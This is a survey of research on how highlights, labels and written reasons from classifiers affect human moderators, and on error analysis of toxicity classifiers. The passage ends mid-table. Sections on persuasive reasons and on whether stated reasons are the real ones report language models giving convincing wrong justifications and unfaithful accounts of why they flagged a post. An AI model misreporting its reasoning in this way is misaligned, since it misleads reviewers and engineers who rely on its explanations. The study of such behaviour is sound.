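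*HoT* (2025) tested highlights in a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The model highlighted the facts it used, and 63 students judged whether each answer was right. Students who saw the highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for those who saw the same answers without them. They recognized 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% without highlights, but only 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 72%. Scores varied widely between students, so these figures are rough.

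The overall effect of highlights depends on how often the AI is right. Highlights raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points when the AI's answer was right and lowered it by 17.4 points when the answer was wrong, so they would raise total accuracy only if more than 75% of the answers were right. If reviewers reacted to flags in the same way, highlights would improve their overall accuracy in a queue where 90% of flags are right. The gain would come entirely from confirming right flags, and reviewers would catch fewer of the wrong ones.

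The students erred in the opposite direction from Carton and colleagues' workers, who became more lenient when they saw highlights. This may be because the highlights marked different things. In *HoT*, they supported a complete argument for an answer, whereas in the toxicity experiment they only pointed to words that might offend. A reviewer who knows that every post in the queue has been flagged could react either way.

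*ComplLLM* (2026) confirms that a prediction alone does little to help people judge toxicity. In its trial, 232 online workers judged conversations between people and chatbots, with a recommendation based on one group of annotators. They were right 50% of the time with only that recommendation, 48% when they also saw a more informative model's prediction, and 61% with short written cues. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 participants in a study of fake reviews also rated written explanations higher than highlights. That study measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether their decisions improved.

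### Judging the post before seeing the highlight

All of these trials showed people the text and the help together. A platform could instead ask reviewers for a first judgement before showing them the highlights. Carton and colleagues suggest that this might reduce bias towards the classifier's prediction, but note that it would save less time.

Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think about a case for themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes them from attempts to reduce over-reliance by explaining the system or showing how certain it is. *Does More Advice Help?* reports that cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance in earlier research.

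The type of explanation also matters. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that in earlier studies, people followed wrong advice less often if they saw the explanation after making a decision. But its own experiment found no such benefit when the explanation gave reasons why the AI's choice was better than the person's. The researchers suspect that this direct challenge was too persuasive. An ordinary highlight may be safer because it does not address the reviewer's decision. A tool that asked a reviewer to reconsider "stupid cow" after they had cleared the post would be closer to the type of explanation that showed no benefit.

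*Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2024) did ask for a judgement first. In it, 114 online workers rated how far they agreed that each of 20 sentences was racist or misogynistic, then rated each sentence again with help from a classifier. One group saw highlights in the sentence, another saw a list of words that the classifier generally associated with that kind of hate, and a third saw both.

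None of the three layouts significantly changed the ratings. One participant wrote that the highlights mostly confirmed what they already thought, and another that the highlighting seemed oddly unfocused. A first judgement may therefore protect reviewers from misleading highlights, but may also stop them from learning from good ones. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities because the sentences had no agreed right answers. Many sentences were also openly hateful, which left reviewers little to reconsider, and the researchers had recruited only enough people to detect a large effect.

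In a real queue, a first judgement would not be fully independent either, because reviewers know that the classifier has flagged every post. To hide this, the platform would have to mix in unflagged posts. Adding one for each of the 28,800 flags would double the reviewers' work from 144 to 288 hours.

Showing the highlight only after certain first judgements takes less work, but it limits which mistakes the highlight can correct. If only reviewers who are about to clear a post see it, they may notice a threat they overlooked, but the highlight cannot prevent a flag on a harmless post from being upheld. Showing it only to reviewers who are about to uphold a flag could lead them to clear harmless posts, but they could also clear an insult because the classifier flagged it for a bad reason.

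A platform could find out which effect is stronger by asking reviewers to judge a random sample of posts, including some without flags, before they see any highlights and then again afterwards. A separate panel would settle the right answers. The platform could then count how often the highlight changed a right judgement to a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse. At 18 seconds each, first judgements on 1,000 posts would take five hours, plus the time for the second look and the panel.

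## Labelled passages and written reasons as aids to reviewers

A highlight shows which words raised a classifier's score, but not what those words are supposed to have done wrong. Other aids try to supply that. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags "A man on the bus called me a stupid cow". The reviewer might see any of these:

| Aid | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Bare highlight | "stupid cow" in colour |
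| Labelled passage | "stupid cow" marked as an insult and "me" marked as its target |
| Rule text | "No slurs, insults or threats. Users may quote them to report or condemn abuse." |
| Written reason | "The post demeans a woman by comparing her to an animal." |

The labels could expose the mistake because they show that the insult is aimed at the person who wrote the post. The rule text mentions the exception for quotations but not whether it applies here. The written reason reads well and is partly true, but it leaves out who is speaking.

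### Professional moderators and labelled passages

Calabrese and colleagues tested two of these aids on their 25 Snapchat moderators. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 with each of three displays:

1. the post alone
2. the post with the text of the rule it supposedly broke
3. the post with labelled passages; in "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" is the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison

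People wrote the labels because the best published program for producing them had an F1 score of only 53 out of 100. To simulate a classifier's mistakes, the researchers included in each set of 800 posts 10% that broke no rule and another 10% that broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation. They edited the wrong explanations by hand because obvious errors might have taught moderators to ignore all the explanations.

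Labelled passages saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds, while rule text saved no time. Nine moderators became significantly faster with labels and three slower, while five became faster with rule text and seven slower. All three who slowed down with labels had seen that display first, so they may still have been getting used to posts unlike those they normally review.

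The moderators' survey answers suggest why the rule text failed. Only 8% consistently took it into account, while 80% looked at it when in doubt and 12% ignored it. People who know a policy by heart learn little from reading it again. By contrast, 60% consistently used the labels, and 84% preferred them to the rule text.

Accuracy did not change significantly with either aid, even on the harmless posts. Labels therefore neither helped moderators catch wrong flags nor led them to confirm wrong flags. Moderators made about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts with each display, so a change of one or two percentage points could have gone undetected. In the earlier example with 19,800 wrong flags, each percentage point is about 200 posts.

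The simulated classifier was also unusually accurate: 90% of its flags were right, and 80% were both right and correctly explained. Some moderators still complained about the mistakes they noticed. Labels from a program that is wrong half the time might not save moderators any time, because they would have to check each label or stop looking at the labels.

### Labels for intent and for groups

In *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labelled passages in a set of training posts, and a smaller model learned to label new posts in the same way. Intent labels named what a passage was doing, such as threatening or derogating, while group labels marked mentions of social groups. Five senior moderators chose the test posts, and the study kept those on which at least four agreed. Then 100 online workers judged about 63 posts each.

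| What workers saw with the post | Right | Seconds per post | Helpfulness of the labels, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent labels | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent labels | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group labels | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group labels | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 | – |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 | – |

Workers with real intent labels were right 13 points more often than workers with random labels, which served as a control, so the content of the labels must have helped, not merely the presence of coloured words. Group labels hardly helped, because they only identify whom a post mentions, which a reader can already see, whereas an intent label such as "derogation" is close to a judgement of the post.

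Workers with intent labels also beat the classifier, which was right 70% of the time. This meets Fok and Weld's standard of complementary performance, although the classifier was weak and the comparison leaves out GPT-4o, the original source of the labels. If GPT-4o could have classified the posts more accurately than the workers did, the labels may mainly have passed its classifications on to them.

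The study does not report false positives separately, so intent labels could have raised accuracy by helping people notice veiled hate, clear harmless posts, or both. The first is plausible because the posts came from a collection chosen for implicit hate. Selecting posts on which the senior moderators agreed also removed many of the borderline cases that cause wrong flags.

Labels slowed these workers down by about six seconds per post, whereas they made the Snapchat moderators faster. On the 28,800 flags in the earlier example, that would add about 50 hours of reviewing instead of saving about 11. Professionals may absorb the labels faster because they already think in such categories. The workers may also have taken longer because they had to rate how helpful the labels were, and had nothing to rate when they saw the post alone.

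### Reasons written by experts and by GPT-3.5

Free text can explain an implication that no single passage contains. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested short statements that name the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies. One post tells a woman to let one of the boys carry something because it is too heavy for her, and its statement is "Implies women are physically weak". For a harmless post, the statement gives the reason it is harmless, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate" for a complaint about the weather.

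The 454 online workers each judged 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten that were subtly toxic, and ten harmless ones that looked toxic. A classifier had misjudged all 20 hard posts, so the ten harmless ones among them are the kind of post a reviewer might see wrongly flagged. Workers saw either no explanation, the name of the targeted group alone, a statement by GPT-3.5, or a statement by two of the researchers. They chose among four actions, from allowing the post to blocking it for everyone.

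Compared with no explanation, expert statements raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on the harmless posts and by 7.2 on the subtly toxic ones. GPT-3.5's statements added only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts. Accuracy here means choosing the correct one of four actions, so some of these gains may come from workers who would have left the post up anyway but now chose correctly between allowing it and adding a warning. Zhang and colleagues describe the result for harmless posts as less significant and recommend looking for better ways to explain why a post is harmless.

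The next table reduces the four actions to two, harmless or toxic, and compares the workers with the statements they read.

| Posts | GPT-3.5's statement was right | Workers who read it were right | Expert statement was right | Workers who read it were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 100% | 64.1% |
| Harmless but looked toxic | 90% | 77.7% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 97.0% |

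Workers did not always follow the statements they read. Although the experts were always right, workers who read their statements still misjudged a fifth of the harmless posts and over a third of the subtly toxic ones. But a wrong statement could make workers much less accurate. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a genealogy site are the same thing, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 called it a joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8% of the workers who read this statement judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who read no statement.

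The 7.7 points are hard to apply to a moderation queue. The experts' statements gave reasons why the harmless posts were harmless, but a tool's explanation of its own wrong flag would support the opposite conclusion. To get statements like the experts', a platform would need a second, more accurate judgement of the post, which it could then use to correct the flag. GPT-3.5 already provided such judgements for this small sample. It was right about nine of the ten harmless posts that the classifier had wrongly flagged, and accepting its verdicts would have been more accurate than asking the workers who read them.

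Workers also took four to five seconds longer per post when they saw the statements, and about four seconds longer even when they saw only the name of the group. Reading one or two words cannot take that long, so Zhang and colleagues infer that the workers were thinking harder. They consider this worthwhile for difficult posts and suggest showing explanations only for those.

### Persuasive reasons for either verdict

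*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) examined the case where a wrong flag comes with a reason supporting it. The researchers took 100 tweets that three annotators had earlier labelled as hateful or normal, with a split vote on half of them. GPT-3 wrote reasons why each tweet was hateful and reasons why it was not, some short and others step by step. A further version gave only background. The study had 2,400 online participants, and three people rated each combination of tweet and text from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

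| Text shown with the tweet | Average rating, non-hateful tweets | Average rating, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short reason why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short reason why it is not | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both short reasons | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step reason why it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step reason why it is not | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step reasons | 3.13 | 4.11 |
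| Background only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

A short argument that a non-hateful tweet was hateful raised its rating by a statistically significant half a point or so. One tweet began "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me". Without help, two of three raters gave it a 2. GPT-3 generated the argument that the tweet "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology", and two of the three raters who read this argument gave the tweet a 4. The same three scored the argument only 2.0 out of 5 for persuasiveness, so a reason may sway people who don't find it convincing. With three raters for each version, the difference for this tweet could also be due to chance.

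Wang and colleagues report that the explanations misled people about roughly 20% of the tweets. This figure counts tweets whose majority verdict differed from the verdict of people who had seen no explanation. Those people were not always right, so some changes may have been corrections. Different people also rated the tweets each time, and two panels of three would disagree about some borderline tweets even without an explanation. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence of persuasion.

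Step-by-step arguments for the wrong verdict moved people less. They raised the ratings of non-hateful tweets by only 0.09 and lowered those of hateful tweets by 0.15, and neither change was significant. Wang and colleagues suspect that readers found these arguments unsound because GPT-3 had to invent convoluted reasoning. More steps may have given readers more chances to notice a mistake. Step-by-step arguments for the right verdict were effective, however, and those explaining why a non-hateful tweet was harmless lowered its rating by 0.47.

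Showing both reasons together left the average ratings almost unchanged, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard. If the two reasons cancel out, though, the reviewer reads much more only to reach the same judgement they would have reached without them. The paired step-by-step reasons averaged 173 words, which take about 43 seconds to read at four words a second, more than twice as long as a Snapchat moderator spends on a post. Of the 300 people who rated tweets with these pairs, 69 never scrolled to the end. Those who stop early may read only the first reason, which argued that the tweet was hateful.

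Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, so they give fewer wrong reasons. That doesn't make the remaining wrong reasons less convincing, and better writing could make them more persuasive.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A written reason can support the right verdict and still misreport how the classifier reached it. Suppose a language model flags "The Muslim guy next door is a moron" and explains that the post insults a neighbour. An engineer can test this explanation by changing one word at a time. If the flag remains when "tall" replaces "Muslim" but disappears when "dentist" replaces "moron", the test supports the explanation. If replacing "Muslim" removes the flag, the model has given an acceptable reason instead of the real one.

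A model's written reason can influence its verdict only if the reason comes first, because the model produces each word from the text before it. Even then, the verdict may still depend mostly on something in the post that the reason does not mention. GPT-3's arguments for both sides of every tweet show that reviewers can infer little from a model's ability to write a reason.

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested whether models stand by their own reasons. They used three Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and one Ministral model:

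1. Ask the model whether a text is toxic and why.
2. Show it the text and its reasons, and ask whether it needs any more.
3. If it called the text toxic, show it one reason at a time and ask whether that reason is enough. If it called the text harmless, leave out one reason at a time and ask whether the rest are enough.

The models' first answers looked plausible, but most of the models failed the later steps. The largest Llama marked its list complete for over 90% of the texts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did so for about half, yet then added reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral marked its list complete only three times in the whole experiment.

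For single reasons, the researchers used this score:

sufficiency of a reason = w × C × (1 − I)

Here w is 1 if the model answers that the reason is enough, 0.5 if it answers that it is unsure and 0.1 if it answers no. C is the model's confidence in that answer, and I is high if the model then generates new and different reasons with high confidence. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did best, with an average of about 0.36, while the largest Llama averaged about 0.10.

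The low scores may exaggerate the problem. The formula assumes that any one reason for calling a text toxic should be enough, but some violations, such as "Women belong in the kitchen", depend on several reasons together. In those cases, a model is correct not to treat one reason as sufficient. Mothilal and colleagues also compare a model's statements with one another, not with what caused its decision, so a model could score well by giving the same false explanation every time.

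Pawar and colleagues came closer to testing whether models' stated reasons are truthful, because they changed the prompts and measured the effect of the factors named in those reasons. The correlations were only moderate, so the stated reasons were informative but unreliable as a guide to which factor mattered most. The models were rating requests to a chatbot, so the result could differ for social media posts.

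As with highlights, a written reason that doesn't reflect why the model flagged the text is a bigger problem for the engineer than for the reviewer, who can act on any reason that is correct and covered by the rule.

### Checklists, word lists and written policies

One way to get a more truthful explanation is to build the decision from parts that people can inspect. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgement of hate speech into ten yes-or-no questions. A language model answers each question in a separate call, without access to the other answers and without giving an overall verdict. The questions include whether the text contains a slur, whether it dehumanises a group and whether it threatens harm. The ninth, meant to prevent false positives, is whether the speaker endorses the hateful message or is quoting, reporting or mocking it.

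The ten answers go to a decision tree, a small program that has learned from labelled posts which answers to check and in what order. For one song lyric, the path was: slur, yes; endorsed by the speaker, no; threat, yes; verdict, not hate speech. The path shows completely and exactly how the answers led to the verdict. It does not explain the answers themselves, which come from a language model with a short written justification for each.

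A platform could write similar questions for the rule about insults. If its model wrongly flagged the post about the bus, the reviewer would see "Is the writer quoting somebody? No" next to the words "called me". The reviewer could quickly check that answer and change it to "yes", and the tree would calculate the new verdict.

A clear path through the decision tree can still lead to a poor decision. Two of the published examples had the same answers at every step, and the tree judged both hateful. Annotators had also labelled the first one hateful, which said that women are worthless. The second used a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves, and annotators had labelled it not hateful. Girón and colleagues call that label a mistake, and they may be right, but none of the ten questions covers whether the speaker belongs to the group. Only about 60% of the training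 posts that followed this path were hateful, so a reviewer who saw the answers without that figure would probably think the verdict much more certain than it was.

The checklist usually separated hateful from harmless posts better than asking the same model for a direct verdict, although the checklist had the advantage of a tree trained on labelled posts. With a Mistral model of 24 billion parameters, ten answers took about 1.2 seconds, so the 28,800 flags would need about ten hours on one graphics card. The study did not test whether the tree's paths help reviewers.

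In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) instead base written reasons on a word list. From the online dictionary Wiktionary they collected 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek expressions that can demean a group, with descriptions of their offensive and harmless meanings. The Greek word "αδελφή", for example, can mean "sister", "nun" or an insult for a gay man. When a listed word appears, a language model uses its description to determine which meaning applies. A second check looks for attacks on groups that use no listed word. The system flags a text if either check finds hate speech, then writes an explanation.

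A team of 18 volunteers from organisations concerned with online safety labelled 1,600 tweets and rated the explanations. These are the results when the system ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7:

| Language | Precision | Content of explanations, out of 5 | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| French | 96% | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Greek | 75% | 3.35 | 4.12 |

In Greek, where a quarter of the flags were wrong, ratings for content fell much further than ratings for fluency, so a fluent explanation is no sign that a flag is right. Liartis and colleagues found that explanations of misclassified texts tended to add irrelevant detail to justify the decision, and some raters noted that explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. Reviewers could perhaps learn to treat irrelevant detail as a warning sign, but the raters had time to think when judging the explanations, and the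 study did not measure whether explanations changed anyone's decision about a post.

Safety models that read a written policy don't necessarily explain how they applied it. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, compared several such systems, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and their own SafePhi. SafePhi is prompted with the policy and must answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the text is unsafe, list the violated categories on the second. A reviewer can see from this output which rule to consider, but not which passage breaks it or whether an exception applies. The output is therefore similar to the rule text that didn't save Snapchat's moderators any time.

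One of the test tweets reported that police had fired more tear gas while a crowd shouted "peace and harmony". SafePhi and OpenAI's moderation tool classified it as unsafe, while Llama Guard and ShieldGemma classified it as safe. Its label in the collection was "unsafe", because Machlovi and colleagues had put all tweets about the use of force at protests in that class. Requiring a reason that states what the tweet's author was advocating would probably reveal this confusion between describing violence and promoting it, whereas a category name would not.

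### Easier to check or easier to believe

Supporters of written reasons can argue that these reasons meet Fok and Weld's demand for explanations that let a person verify the answer. A reviewer can check a statement such as "The writer is threatening his neighbour" against the post, whereas a highlight alone contains no claim to check. The opposing argument is that people often don't check, and that they can use a fluent sentence as a ready-made justification for agreeing.

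The experiments support both arguments, but for different kinds of written reason. Reviewers can easily verify claims about what is on the page, such as who the target is and whether the words are a quotation. Claims about what a post implies are harder to verify. No passage in the tweet about Nazis settles whether it "downplays" their ideology, so a reader who doubts the claim has to work out the meaning alone, which the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary. Few people miss an open insult, so reviewers also need the most help with implications.

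The effect of an explanation may depend as much on who reads it as on its format. Calabrese and colleagues found no loss of accuracy among professionals, even when the labels were wrong, while the evidence that explanations persuade readers comes mostly from online workers who read free text. Professionals know the policy they apply, so they might resist a bad argument better, but they also judge hundreds of posts in a row, which could make them more likely to accept a reason without checking it.

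Showing reviewers arguments on both sides may be safer than giving them a single reason. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, gave 450 people in Germany a simulated social media feed and asked them to report illegal posts under the right section of criminal law. One group saw a suggested section with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several sections with no suggestion, and a third had no help.

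| | Suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right section when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right section when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Compared with a single suggestion, showing people arguments on both sides lowered their accuracy by 4.7 points when the AI was right, a difference that was not statistically significant, and raised it by 28 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, showing both sides produces more right answers overall if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time, since 4.7 / (4.7 + 28) = 0.14. Below that rate, the single suggestion does better on average, but people still make more errors with it when the AI is wrong.

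The experiment cannot show whether this would help when a harmless post is flagged, because the AI's mistake was to suggest the wrong law for a post that was illegal, and Sekwenz and colleagues excluded participants who reported harmless posts. There was no sign that balanced arguments made people more lenient. When the AI favoured a law that was too broad, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

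A written reason can also explain why the classifier is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes explanations of a verdict from explanations of a model's uncertainty about it, and cites recent work suggesting that people may find the second kind helpful. For the post about the bus, such a note might read: "Contains an insult, but 'called me' suggests that the writer is repeating it." This would be very useful to a reviewer, but a model that can write it has already detected the quotation and will often not flag the post. Such notes are therefore most likely to be missing from wrong flags, where reviewers need them.

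## Finding patterns in wrong flags

A reviewer who clears the *Times* sentence corrects one flag, but the classifier doesn't change and will probably flag similar harmless sentences. Error analysis is the search for what such mistakes have in common, so its results describe the classifier itself. It might show, for example, that a sixth of the classifier's wrong flags are on quotations.

### The procedure

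1. Draw a random sample from all flags, including those that reviewers cleared and those that nobody appealed.
2. Have at least two people judge each post against the rule without seeing the classifier's score or the earlier decision. A third person settles disagreements.
3. Set aside the posts whose recorded label was wrong.
4. Sort the remaining wrong flags by suspected cause, allowing more than one cause per post.
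5. Count the posts under each cause.
6. Test each suspected cause by editing the posts and running the classifier again.

At 18 seconds per judgement, it takes two hours of work in total for two people to each judge the same 200 flags. In the earlier example, where 69% of flags are wrong, that would give about 138 wrong flags to sort. At 90% precision, it would give only about 20, and finding 200 wrong flags would mean judging 2,000 flags, or 20 hours of work.

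Label errors can make a correct flag look wrong or a wrong flag look correct. The collection that Machlovi and colleagues assembled from older datasets labels as unsafe the tweet "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" and another saying that somebody "was given a traditional moslem sea burial". ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation tool both flagged the second tweet, and those flags count as correct under the collection's labels. An engineer who studied only the flags on posts labelled safe would miss this mistake. Rechecking only the apparent mistakes also biases the count, because corrections can only make the classifier look better.

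Editing the text shows whether a suspected cause is the real one. *ToxCCIn* (2021) describes a classifier that wrongly flagged a sentence and gave "brown" the highest toxicity score of any word in it. The researchers tried other versions of the sentence, and "brown" scored highest every time. The same classifier reacted to the last two letters of the misspelled word "magnificient", possibly because its training data often included "ignorant" and "arrogant", which have the same ending. An engineer could check this by testing other harmless words that end in "nt".

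Editing a single post helps estimate whether a word was necessary for that flag. Repeating the edit on every post in a category shows how many of the category's flags the suspected cause explains. *DART* (2026) reports such a test on the chatbot answers whose hate scores had risen most after the chatbot was retrained. A hate detector flagged 68% of the answers before another model reworded them and 46% afterward. Wording therefore explained some of the flags, but many of the answers had to name a group or repeat a hateful claim to refute it.

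### Why appealed posts are a poor sample

Appeals give a platform a ready-made collection of disputed decisions, but authors choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 600 posts that quote insults and 400 that contain reclaimed slurs. If 10% of the first group appeal and 2% of the second, the platform receives 60 appeals about quotations and 8 about reclaimed slurs. Posts with reclaimed slurs make up 40% of the wrong removals but only 12% of the appeals, so an engineer who relied on appeals would give them too little attention.

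Appeals also leave out the wrong flags that reviewers cleared. Appeals are still a good source of suspected causes, and the engineer can then count how often each one appears in a random sample.

### An early list of causes

In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (2018), van Aken, Risch and colleagues combined several classifiers and analysed the remaining mistakes. The combined classifier made 1,581 apparent false positives on Wikipedia comments, and the researchers read a random 200 of them. It made 58 on a smaller collection of tweets, and they read them all.

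| Suspected cause | Example | Wikipedia | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful label | "IF YOU LOOK THIS UP UR A DUMB RUSSIAN" | 53% | 10% |
| Swear word | "Oh, I feel like such an asshole now. Sorry, bud." | 60% | 77% |
| Quotation or reference | "I deleted the Jews are dumb comment." | 17% | 8% |
| Rare word or slang | "WTF man. Dan Whyte is Scottish" | 8% | 17% |

If the researchers' reading is right, about 840 of the 1,581 flags counted as wrong on Wikipedia comments were correct. That estimate comes from a sample of 200, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The researchers also knew that the classifier had flagged every comment they were rereading, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. A later paper, *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023), counted 46 label errors among ChatGPT's apparent mistakes. Others involved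 sarcasm or comments that depended on context.

The 60% for swear words is harder to interpret. It is the share of the wrongly flagged comments that contained a swear word, and some of those may have been flagged for another reason. To measure a pattern, the engineer also has to check how common it is among the harmless comments that the classifier passed. If 60% of those contained swear words too, swearing would not explain the wrong flags. That is very unlikely on Wikipedia, but less so in a collection of tweets that researchers gathered by searching for offensive words.

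### Comparing slices

A slice is a subset of texts that share a feature, such as all harmless posts containing the word "gay". The simplest measurement compares the false positive rate inside the slice with the rate elsewhere. The result depends on the threshold, and platforms use different thresholds for different purposes.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed scores that need no threshold. Dixon and colleagues had introduced one such score a year earlier, but it changed with the proportion of toxic posts in each group, and a single number could hide different kinds of bias. The newer score for wrong flags compares harmless posts that name a group with toxic posts that do not:

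BPSN AUC = P(a random harmless post naming the group scores lower than a random toxic post not naming it)

The abbreviation stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and AUC is the usual name for a probability of this kind. A value of 1 means the classifier always puts the two posts in the right order, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose three harmless posts containing "gay" score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and three toxic posts without the word score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Six of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the value is 0.67. Any threshold low enough to catch all three toxic posts would also flag two of the harmless ones.

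Borkan and colleagues applied the score to two versions of Perspective, using 77,000 sentences that Dixon's team had generated from templates with 50 identity terms. Jigsaw had retrained the later version to reduce this bias.

| Identity term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| "homosexual" | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| "gay" | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| "lesbian" | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| "transgender" | 0.93 | 0.99 |

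The first version usually scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence without it. But when both sentences contained the word, it scored the toxic one higher 98% of the time. The word raised the scores of harmless and toxic sentences alike, so no single threshold worked both for sentences containing it and for the rest.

A second measure, the average equality gap, compares harmless posts with other harmless posts and so detects smaller shifts. It ranges up to 0.5, with 0 meaning no shift, and for "gay" it hardly changed between versions, from 0.48 to 0.47. After retraining, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless sentence without it 97% of the time. Retraining had mostly brought the scores below those of toxic sentences without removing the word's effect on them.

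The researchers repeated the comparison on 1.8 million real comments that people had labeled for toxicity. People also labeled 450,000 of these for the groups mentioned, which let them include phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity terms could miss. The researchers found more bias with the real comments than with the templates. Results improved between the two versions for short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of its new training data, but changed much less across comments of all lengths.

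In the same data, about 28% of the comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. This imbalance may explain the bias, because a classifier trained on similar data can reduce its errors by treating words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity. Dixon's team had traced much of Perspective's bias to such imbalances in its training data.

### Functional tests

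A slice of real posts mixes many features, whereas a functional test isolates one by using short sentences written for the purpose. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the 29 functional tests in *HateCheck* after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain harmless sentences that each differ only slightly from a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every sentence. The researchers dropped any sentence on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with others made from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

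The next table gives the share of harmless sentences that three older classifiers wrongly flagged. The BERT and Perspective results come from Röttger and colleagues. The Llama-3 results come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which averaged them over several definitions of hate speech.

| Type of harmless sentence | BERT | Perspective, December 2020 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
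| Quotes hate in order to condemn it | 73% | 84% | 94% |
| Refers to hate in order to condemn it | 71% | 82% | 80% |
| Reclaimed slur | 61% | 72% | 71% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87% | 96% | 37% |
| Positive statement about a group | 78% | 46% | 15% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 79% | 16% | 8% |
| Harmless swearing | 1% | 2% | 6% |

Llama-3 had largely stopped flagging plain mentions of a group, but it flagged nearly every sentence that quoted hate to condemn it. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown this difference. The results for swearing also qualify van Aken's list, since all three classifiers handled harmless swear words well in simple sentences.

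Current models do far better. The four that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 had balanced accuracies between 95% and 97%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it. In its written reasons, the model often mentioned the quotation but still gave the derogatory words as grounds for the flag.

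Swapping group names within a template can also expose misses. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Its reasons followed a pattern in 22 of the 30 templates where it did so. The reason for the sentence about women described personal dislike or denied that a group was the target, while the reason for the same sentence about another group cited that group's protected status.

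A good HateCheck result rules out a weakness only in sentences like those tested, which average nine words. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten more languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. Real posts are also harder to classify. Machlovi and colleagues report an average F1 of 92 for existing moderation models on GPT-HateCheck, a set of machine-written test sentences, but 77 for OpenAI's tool and 74 for Llama Guard on their collection of human-labelled posts. Doubtful labels such as the one on the burial tweet probably account for part of the drop.

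Reclaimed slurs show the difference most clearly. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each judged by at least five members of the community concerned. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one. No system agreed reliably with the community's judgement, and for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers, nearly all agreed less often than expected by chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both with extra definitions in the prompt. Most of these systems are older than the ones Wang and Song tested, which may explain part of the contrast.

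### Averaging word scores over many posts

Functional tests need a suspicion to start from. Pooled attribution scores can supply one. The engineer calculates word scores for thousands of posts, averages them for each word and reads the top of the list, as Kennedy and colleagues did. The order depends on the calculation, as these invented figures show:

| Word | Posts containing it | Average score | Total score |
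|---|---|---|---|
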